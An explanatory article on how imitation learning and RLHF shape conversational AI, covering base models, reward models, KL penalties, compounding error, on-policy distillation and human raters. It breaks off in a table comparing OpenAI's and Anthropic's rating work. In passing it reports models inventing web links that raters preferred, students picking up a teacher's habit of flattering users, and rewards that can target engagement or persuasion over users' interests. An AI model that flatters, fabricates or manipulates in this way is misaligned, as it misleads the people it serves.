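# How Imitation Learning and Reward Models Trained on Human Feedback Shape Conversational AI

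## From predicting text to holding a conversation

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT are language models, which are neural networks that compute how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. This ability alone is not enough to hold a conversation, so developers train the network further, a stage called post-training. Two post-training methods have the most influence on how the finished system talks. In imitation learning, people write example replies, and training makes the network more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge replies that the network has produced, and a separate network, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

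The procedure lets developers choose what the score measures. They usually choose the approval of paid raters, but they can instead reward a purchase, a longer chat or a changed opinion. The same methods therefore work equally well for building helpful assistants and persuasive systems.

### What a base model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this to produce a sentence or a page. Pretraining runs the model over a huge collection of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to give more probability to the token that actually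 came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

A base model treats a question as the beginning of a document to continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, a question about the purpose of a list named C, followed by the nine lines of code that used it. GPT-3 continued with four options lettered A to D and then stopped. This was a sensible prediction, because a question followed by code often comes from a quiz, where the options come next. In other documents an answer comes next, and GPT-3 did answer the same question in about half of its attempts.

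Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation for another prompt in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might set out theories of gravity and the Big Bang, because "it's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Fortune (2022) described GPT-3 instead answering that prompt with a series of similar phrases, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. Larger base models do this too. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on the method, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice GPT-3's parameters. Given a sentence to complete about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

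A base model has most of the ability to answer questions before post-training. If the text before a question contains a few questions with good answers, a good answer becomes the likely continuation, and GPT-3 users got useful work from the model by writing such openings. Post-training makes these openings unnecessary, but to test the base model fairly, two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the one that worked best.

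A text predictor can take turns because software presents the conversation to it as one long document, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The model continues the document from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When the user writes again, the software passes the whole exchange back to the model with the new message at the end.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

RLHF takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, gets scores for them and shifts towards those that score well. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats the prompt as the situation, the whole reply as the action and the language model as the policy. The probability of a reply is the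 product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.36.

The reward is a numerical score. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward, but a conversation has no points, so developers have to get the number from people or from something that stands in for them. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, the model receives one reward for a complete reply to one prompt, and the trial ends there. They also noted that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. The algorithm would run the same way whether the reward reflected the customer's goal or the users' own.

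Training on a reward changes the policy, and developers need a measure of how far. They use the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. Here one is the policy in training, written π, and the other is the reference model, written ρ, usually a copy of the model from before reward training began:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

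Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, one blunt and one warm, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Reward training then raises the probability of the warm reply to 0.9 and lowers that of the blunt one to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the policy were identical to the reference model and about 0.69 if the policy always gave the warm reply.

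The divergence depends heavily on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model had given the warm reply a probability of only 0.01, the same policy of 0.9 and 0.1 would have a divergence of 3.82 nats, about ten times as much. Making a rare reply the usual one produces a much larger divergence than moving probability between replies that were both already common.

During reward training, developers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so departing from the reference model helps only when it raises the reward model's score by more than the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the replies and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In some of their experiments, they also asked raters to judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent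 and on topic.

### The standard sequence

InstructGPT is the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and The RLHF Book treats its training procedure as the canonical recipe. The OpenAI researchers divide the procedure into three steps. Including pretraining and counting the collection of judgements separately makes five.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Scale in InstructGPT |
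|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A large body of text | The base model | GPT-3, in sizes up to 175 billion parameters |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The base model; demonstrations, each a prompt with a written reply | The SFT model, which answers by default | About 13,000 prompts |
| Comparison | Prompts; several model replies to each; people's rankings of them | Pairs of replies, one better and one worse | About 33,000 prompts |
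| Reward modelling | A copy of the SFT model without its output layer; the pairs | The reward model, which turns a prompt and a reply into one number | 6 billion parameters |
| Optimisation | The SFT model; the reward model; prompts without any human labels | The final policy | About 31,000 prompts |

About 40 contractors provided the demonstrations and comparisons. For the demonstrations, they wrote the reply they thought the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Fine-tuning then raised the probability of those replies, token by token, much as pretraining had done with web pages. For the comparisons, they ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which is an efficient way to collect judgements because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. The reward model was then trained on these pairs until the reply people preferred tended to get the higher score.

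No person takes part in the last step. The policy produces a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, the software subtracts the KL penalty, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. This loop can run far more often than any team of raters could keep up with. However, it trains the policy on the reward model's prediction of human judgement, so any errors in that prediction are treated as if they were human preferences.

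The SFT model is used in every later step. It generates most of the replies that people compare, its weights initialise the reward model, and it serves as both the starting point for the final policy and the reference model that limits how far that policy drifts. Imitation therefore largely determines which replies people judge. Developers can partly reduce this dependence by collecting comparisons on replies from the latest policy, fitting a new reward model and optimising against it, though in InstructGPT most of the comparisons still came from the SFT models.

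All this takes far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the computation for pretraining the largest GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations a second for 24 hours), against 4.9 for the imitation step and 60 for the optimisation. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) notes that post-training used under 2 per cent of the compute and data used in pretraining, and concludes that it has a limited ability to teach anything new and is better thought of as "unlocking" what GPT-3 could already do.

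### From film subtitles to ChatGPT

Imitation learning and reward models come from separate lines of research, and researchers applied imitation learning to conversation first. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network at Google to predict the next turn of a dialogue from the turns before it, without the handwritten rules that most chatbots then relied on. One version learned from the chat logs of an IT helpdesk and could guide a user from a failed network connection to a working login. Another learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle files did not show who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each sentence as a reply to the one before.

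The subtitle version held short conversations and answered simple questions, but it had no stable character. It said it was a lawyer when the user asked about its job, then said it was a doctor when the user asked what it did. Vinyals and Le expected this from such a simple model and dataset. Their more lasting criticism was that the training objective was wrong, because people talk to exchange information and pursue longer-term goals, and predicting the next turn captures neither.

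*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to train on goals that nobody can write down, using simulated robots and Atari games. It started from tasks that people can recognise but not necessarily perform. For example, a backflip is hard to demonstrate in a robot body with many joints and an inhuman shape, and it is hard to write a formula that rewards one, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one or marked the two as equal or impossible to compare. Each pair took them three to five seconds. A network learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on its predictions while new choices kept coming in. Such training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, but with the predictor,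 people had to look at less than 1 per cent of it.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their raters read four continuations of a passage and picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive, or read four summaries of an article and picked the best. In early trials, raters had struggled to give texts consistent absolute scores. Because the policy began as a model that already wrote passable English, reward training only had to adjust its output. The researchers gave the summarising policy no demonstrations of its task before reward training.

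In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with imitation, fine-tuning a GPT-3-style model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected comparisons, trained a reward model on them and optimised against it, so they applied every step in the table to a single task. They kept the later steps because copying human text is a different aim from writing well. Imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym as the same kind of error, and it teaches the model to reproduce the bad summaries in the collection as well as the good ones. They also trained and supervised their raters much more closely, because raters in the 2019 project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor.

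InstructGPT widened the task from summaries to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test page. People seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions because they had no reason to expect it to follow them, so contractors had to write the earliest prompts themselves. Conversation was still a minor use, making up only 8.4 per cent of the customer prompts in the comparison data, while nearly half asked for a piece of writing.

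OpenAI (2022) reports that it trained the first version of ChatGPT with the InstructGPT procedure but different data, starting from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult a model's suggestions when writing the assistant's lines. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted to the same dialogue format. To collect comparisons for the reward models, it took conversations between trainers and the system, picked one of the system's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then used the reward models to fine-tune the system with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

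So trainers still judged one message at a time. They could consider the earlier conversation when ranking the alternatives, but nobody scored how the conversation turned out. Vinyals and Le's complaint about training a model to predict the next turn also applies, in part, to training it to produce a next turn that people approve of.

ChatGPT has changed substantially since then, as OpenAI now notes in its post, and RLHF has become one part of a longer process. The RLHF Book describes current practice as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF) and a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics in which a program can check the answer. The newer stage uses a growing share of computing resources. It is less useful for making replies tactful, clear or convincing, because a program can't check for those qualities,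 so developers still train for them using people's judgements or a network's predictions of those judgements.

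## Imitation: learning replies from written examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining, next-token prediction, but on conversations in which a person or another model wrote the assistant's replies.

### From a conversation to a training example

Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. Lambert describes the three usual roles in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies The RLHF Book. The system message gives background instructions such as a persona, the user's messages contain what the person typed, and the assistant's messages contain the replies. In his example, the system message tells the chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Software called a chat template turns the list into the string of tokens that the model reads, marking the start and end of each message.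 Each model family has its own markers, and a small mismatch between the template and the software that cuts text into tokens can ruin a training run.

A model learns to stop from the closing marker. When the finished system writes a reply, the software keeps drawing tokens until that marker comes up, so the marker has to become likely where a good reply would end. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study of fine-tuning on very little data, added a new token for this purpose. The existing end-of-text token could also have stopped the reply, but it might have carried over another meaning from pretraining.

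The string contains the user's words as well as the assistant's, and developers usually want the model to learn only the assistant's part. The training software therefore gives each token a weight of 1 if it belongs to an assistant message and 0 if it doesn't. Tokens with weight 0 still serve as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In a conversation with ten replies, developers can give a weight of 1 to all ten or only the last. The same method works for other roles. To fine-tune a model on persuasive dialogues, a developer gives the persuader's turns a weight of 1 and the listener's a weight of 0.

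### The loss and the update

Write the whole conversation as tokens $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and let $m_t$ be the weight of token $t$. The loss, a number that training tries to make small, is the negative log-likelihood of the counted tokens:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t\,\ln \pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ is the probabilities it computes with them. Suppose the demonstrated answer to the helicopter question is "Not one", followed by the closing marker, and the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which add up to about 2.53. The probability of the whole reply is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and −ln 0.08 is also about 2.53, so lowering the total loss is the same as making the whole reply more likely. If training raised all three probabilities to 0.9, the total loss would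 fall to 0.32.

The model computes the probability of "one" given that "Not" came before it, although it would have begun its own reply with "Not" only half the time. During fine-tuning, the earlier part of the reply always comes from the demonstration, not the model.

The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. For the demonstrated token, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is its probability minus 1. For every other token, the slope is that token's probability. Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the demonstrated token's score, and raises it more when the model gave that token a lower probability. The score for "one", the second token, goes up in proportion to 0.8, while the score for "Not", the first token, goes up in proportion to only 0.5.

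Suppose only two other words were possible at the second position, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. One step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, would raise the probability of "one" from 0.2 to 0.50 and lower that of the most likely word from 0.7 to 0.39. Real training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting weights that also affect every other prediction, and uses far smaller steps. Lambert gives a typical step size (the learning rate) of 0.00001 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining, and explains that the lower rate helps keep the model from fitting a narrow set of texts too closely.

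Training may need few updates. Zhou and colleagues had 1,000 examples and processed them in batches of 32, so one pass over the data took about 31 updates. They trained for 15 passes but hand-picked versions of the model from between the fifth and tenth, after roughly 150 to 310 updates. They chose by hand because the model's prediction loss on unseen examples did not track the quality of its replies. For instance, a model earns no credit under the formula for "None at all", which would have answered the helicopter question equally well.

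### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. They record what an expert does in each situation and train a network to predict the expert's action. Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a network from the late 1980s, learned to steer a van from a human driver's demonstrations. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. In a conversational model, the situation is the conversation so far, including the part of the reply already written. The action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the demonstration.

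ALVINN's training had a gap that language models share. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the demonstrations contained hardly any examples of steering back from the edge of the road, and the network had little training to draw on if it drifted there. A fine-tuned language model was likewise trained only to continue replies that were good up to that point, but in use it has to continue replies it began itself, including any mistakes it has made.

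Small error rates add up quickly over a long reply. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being a slip, meaning a token the expert would not have written, the chance of a 200-token reply with no slips is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per token, it is about 82 per cent. This assumes slips are independent and equally likely at every point. It also counts harmless oddities of wording as failures, so 13 per cent is not an estimate of the share of good replies. What happens after a slip matters more than these probabilities.

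Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online* Learning, give the result in this form:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, the clone's is $\hat\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the clone's error rate in situations the expert would reach. One factor of $T$ appears because the clone can make a mistake at any step, and the other because a single mistake can affect all the steps that follow. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 200 steps, the clone's expected cost can exceed the expert's by up to 4, compared with 0.02 if each mistake affected only its own step. At 400 steps,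 the limit rises to 16.

The bound is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which an error rate of 1 per cent leads to about 76 expected mistakes over 200 steps. A predictor that saw the correct previous answer at every step would be expected to make 2. The example is a chain of two-way choices in which each depends on the last, so one error makes every later answer wrong until a second error reverses it. Errors in ordinary prose usually do less damage, because a writer can recover from a clumsy phrase in the next sentence. A reply that starts by agreeing with a false premise is closer to Kääriäinen's example.

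In Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, the learner acts and an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached. They add the expert's answers to the training data, train the learner again and repeat. The learner's extra errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task, if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. They demonstrated the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Using DAgger for conversation would mean asking a person to take over thousands of half-finished replies, many of them already going wrong.

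Foster, Block and Misra (2024) disputed that cloning needs such a remedy at all. As Rohatgi and colleagues explain their result, cloning with the log loss (the loss above) can avoid the growth with length entirely. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed and let the number of steps grow. Foster, Block and Misra instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed and ask how far the learned distribution over complete replies can be from the expert's. A longer demonstration also contains more tokens to learn from, which can offset the extra chances to slip. For $n$ demonstrations and a set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

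$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi^*)\le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If each complete reply is scored for quality from 0 to 1, the clone's average score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's. For example, with a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the squared distance is at most 0.0034 and the shortfall at most 0.058, whether the replies have 20 tokens or 2,000.

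The result depends on several assumptions. The demonstrations must be independent samples of the expert's behaviour, and training must find the policy that fits them best. The set of candidate policies must not grow too much as replies get longer, which sharing one set of weights across all positions helps to ensure. Most importantly, the set must contain the expert's own policy. Rohatgi and colleagues found that without this last condition, the dependence on length returns. Even when the model can represent a policy that approximates the expert well, next-token prediction can produce one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows in proportion to length. They also proved that no objective formed by summing a loss over tokens can do better in general.

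Rohatgi and colleagues say the condition may fail when a weak student is trained on a powerful teacher's output. Demonstrations written by people are plausibly another such case, because the writer may look things up or know the answer from experience, and the model sees none of that. The optimistic theorem therefore weakens the claim that cloning must fail on long replies, but gives little assurance about a particular chatbot.

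An experiment on trained language models shows how one mistake can lead to others. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of still being error-free by turn 15. The researchers then rewrote the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though an update counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total. Using a larger model did not remove the effect.

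Sinha and colleagues suggest that next-token training is the cause, because a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely escaped the problem. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could carry out more than 100. Imitation was only part of these models' training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. We also can't learn much about conversation from a test of adding numbers, and the evidence on conversation is less encouraging. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues as finding that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover.

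### What imitation transfers

Two 2023 studies examined how much a model gains from copying replies, and both attributed most of the effect to style. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach that format.

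They tested this on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa with 1,000 examples and no reward training. Most of the examples came from the web: 400 were highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 were wikiHow articles and 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the subjects but kept the style of the answers uniform, for instance by dropping Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters.

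Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Claude's in 46 per cent, Bard's in 58 per cent, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 per cent. LIMA also usually beat the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves, they rated half of them excellent and failed six.

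Some behaviour needed few examples. None of the 1,000 training examples was a conversation of more than one exchange, yet the model could hold such a conversation, and adding 30 examples made it much better at this. Refusals were less reliable. After training on 13 examples of declining a harmful request, the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It did worst when that intent was implied rather than stated.

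In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT graded replies for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style gave an average grade half a point higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also led to better grades than wikiHow's uniform how-to prompts, although the two sites differ in other ways. Adding more examples of the same kind improved grades little.

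*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported on models fine-tuned to copy ChatGPT's replies, an approach that at the time looked like a cheap way to match it. Human judges rated these models well because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured, but their factual accuracy was much worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, models trained on a broad range of ChatGPT's output did no better than before fine-tuning, and some did worse. Adding more imitation data brought their style steadily closer to ChatGPT's. They also became more cautious, like ChatGPT, and produced significantly less toxic text than the models they started from.

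Zhou and colleagues evaluated LIMA mainly by asking people to choose between two replies, and *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* found that such judges can miss weak facts when a reply's style is good. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to give replies people like, but weaker evidence that more examples could not have added any ability.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that formatting and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while performance on reasoning tasks keeps rising with more data. The 2026 study used a 1-billion-parameter model and found that examples teaching only the form of an answer were enough preparation for reinforcement learning, which then improved the reasoning. Its researchers expect larger models to need even less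 preparation, but they have not tested this.

Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance on a task should level off very quickly if the model already has the ability, and they rejected it when performance kept climbing. A defender could answer that the extra examples only made an existing ability easier to draw out. Without a precise definition, the same learning curve fits both readings, so the paper proposes one based on information theory.

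Developers have moved away from tiny datasets. LIMA's examples came to about 750,000 tokens. Lambert puts the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, at about 300 million tokens, and the reasoning data for Olmo 3, about a year later, at about 20 billion. Much of this growth comes from longer examples that include worked reasoning. Strong models now write most of the replies in such datasets, though people still supply examples for new or specialised tasks, such as those in law and healthcare. Developers therefore routinely train on model-written replies, the practice the 2023 study warned about, but they use far more data, filter it heavily and include examples aimed at particular skills. The study's result still applies when developers train a weaker model on a broad sample of a better chatbot's answers as a cheap way to match its abilities.

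How well a dataset works depends on more than its size. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different combinations of base model and dataset. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, consistently indicated how much fine-tuning would help, and was often a better guide than the similarity between the training data and the test. Some pairings of data and task helped every base model, while others helped only some, so a dataset that worked for LLaMa in 2023 may not work for another model.

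### Copying answers the model does not know

One argument holds that imitation can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a demonstration gives the birth year of a minor poet. The person who wrote it looked the year up, but the model spreads its probability evenly over 50 plausible years, 2 per cent each. The loss on the correct year is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, so the update strongly raises that year's probability. With enough repetition, the model will memorise this poet's year, but that won't help it give the correct year for any other poet.

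The model can carry the form of the answer over to other questions. If every such demonstration states a year and none expresses uncertainty, the loss falls as the model stops expressing doubt. When asked about a poet who was not in the data, the model is now more likely to state a year, but it still has only a 2 per cent chance of being right. The log loss does not prevent this, because a model that can't tell which of 50 answers is correct minimises the loss by giving each a probability equal to the frequency it would have in the data. Drawing a token from that distribution produces a precise, confident guess.

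Examples that express doubt would help only if they matched what the model can and can't answer. A writer who answers "I don't know" to a question that the model could have answered trains it to hold back. The writer and the model can each answer questions that the other can't, and the writer can't tell which ones the model can answer. Developers could first ask the model each question several times, then keep the factual answer where the model is usually right and write an admission of ignorance where it isn't.

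The evidence is consistent with this argument but doesn't settle it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites two 2024 studies for the claim that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage disrupts its consistency and worsens hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. It connects this with other findings that fine-tuning changes how confident a model's responses are but leaves the place where it stores facts largely unchanged. The ChatGPT imitators also fit the argument. They were trained on answers from a more knowledgeable system and acquired its confidence but not its accuracy.

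Those imitators could also have got worse because any fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows, and a drop on a factual test looks the same under either explanation. To separate the two, an experiment has to keep the number of demonstrations fixed, vary the share whose facts the model lacks, and test the model on other questions. Errors on those questions should rise with the share of unfamiliar facts if the argument is right, but the share should make little difference if fine-tuning simply erodes knowledge. The argument also covers only one source of invented facts, since a base model that has never seen a demonstration will readily complete a false sentence.

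### On-policy distillation

Fixed demonstrations give a model no practice in continuing its own replies. DAgger addressed this problem by having an expert comment on what the learner did. On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models, with another model as the expert. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model being trained (the policy), and "distillation" means transferring the behaviour of one model, the teacher, to another, the student. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes the basic procedure, in which the student writes a reply and the teacher scores every token.

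Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student writes three tokens to which it gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the teacher, given the same prompt and preceding tokens, assigns them 0.6, 0.05 and 0.5. The scores are 0, −2.30 and 0.22. Training leaves the first token's probability roughly unchanged, makes the second token much less likely in that context and the third slightly more likely. The student then writes new replies and the process repeats.

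Averaged over many replies, this procedure reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. RLHF uses the same quantity to keep a policy near its reference model, but here reducing it is the whole aim. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) calls the method a core post-training technique and notes that it gives a denser signal than supervised fine-tuning on fixed text. A demonstration provides one acceptable token at each position, whereas a teacher can assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The student also gets this feedback in situations created by its own mistakes.

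The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models must normally split text into tokens the same way. A company that can only read a rival chatbot's replies therefore can't use the method in this form and has to imitate the text instead. The method also takes more computation than training on stored demonstrations, because the teacher has to process each new batch of the student's writing.

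*Latent-MOPD* and other papers cite Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, as the example of on-policy distillation used alongside supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Several recipes published in 2026 use more than one teacher. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes seven specialist teachers. The student starts as a general SFT model. It works through batches of 512 prompts, writing one reply to each, and the software sends each reply to the specialist for its subject. This stage uses no other reward and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) assigns teachers by type of decision in a system that can see and use tools. Text teachers supervise planning and tool choice, and vision teachers supervise decisions that depend on an image.

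Developers differ on how much of the teacher's probability distribution to use. The Motif 3 team recorded only the probability the teacher gave to the token the student had written, although their software could handle the full distribution. This signal can mark a token as bad without indicating what should replace it. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compared this approach with training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens at each position. The second approach worked better overall for its 0.8-billion-parameter student, particularly at reading documents. The researchers suggest that a small model benefits from learning the teacher's relative probabilities for several candidate tokens. This result may not apply to conversational models, because the student was a document reader.

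Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Distill What You Trust* that assigning one teacher to a whole reply requires every prompt to have a subject label, and that the expertise needed may change partway through. For example, a reply to someone worried about debt might begin with reassurance and end with arithmetic. Their method reweights all the teachers at each token, giving more influence to those whose preferences have moved furthest from a shared reference model, because specialists tend to differ from it most on their own subject.

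The teacher does not have to be a larger model. In *One Student, Many Teachers*, the teacher is the student's own network with a learned prompt in front of it, and training makes the behavior produced by the prompt permanent. With any teacher, the student can learn the teacher's manner as well as its skills, including a habit of flattering users, because the score only measures how closely the student agrees with the teacher.

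On-policy training does not eliminate compounding error either. Rohatgi and colleagues' limit on losses summed over tokens also applies to methods in which an expert labels the learner's own behaviour, so a student too weak to represent its teacher can still do worse as replies get longer. The teacher also has to be trained first. The OvisOCR3 specialists began with supervised fine-tuning, then improved through reinforcement learning on rewards designed for their subjects.

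## Who judges the replies: raters, users and AI judges

Imitation needs a person or a model that can already write a good reply, while training on judgements needs only someone who can recognise one. People could judge the robot backflips without being able to demonstrate them, and someone who has never written a eulogy can usually pick the better of two drafts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules.

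Their own results give this idea some support. At Anthropic, they trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices and hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gave helpful, honest answers. Crowdworkers preferred the model's replies to the writers' about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers advise caution about this figure, and these crowdworkers were like those whose choices had trained the model. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it perilous to test a model with the raters who trained it. A good result on such a test shows that the model has learned to match the raters' judgements, but it doesn't show that those judgements capture what matters.

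### When a good reply is hard to recognise

Some replies take work to judge. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, cite a study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. These figures don't prove that people chose wrong answers, because the preferred answers could all have been among the 48 per cent without errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

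A clearer example comes from Anthropic, whose model could not use the internet and often invented web addresses. Bai, Jones and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the workers often preferred replies with links that did not work. Anyone can test a link in seconds, so the workers probably could have spotted the error but didn't check.

Raters also make mistakes on comparisons designed to have a right answer. Anthropic researchers wrote a set of these to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and people chose the intended reply 75 per cent of the time on average. Hosking and colleagues found that raters agreed much less about whether a reply contained a factual error than about whether it refused to answer (0.64 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

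People can reliably judge qualities that are visible in the reply itself, which usually include tone, clarity and whether it does what was requested. To judge facts or code, they may need nearly as much knowledge or effort as the writer. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT contractors to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. This probably kept out some bad judgements, but it also left less data on the subjects where judging is hardest.

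### Paid raters

OpenAI and Anthropic organised their rating work differently in 2022.

| | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
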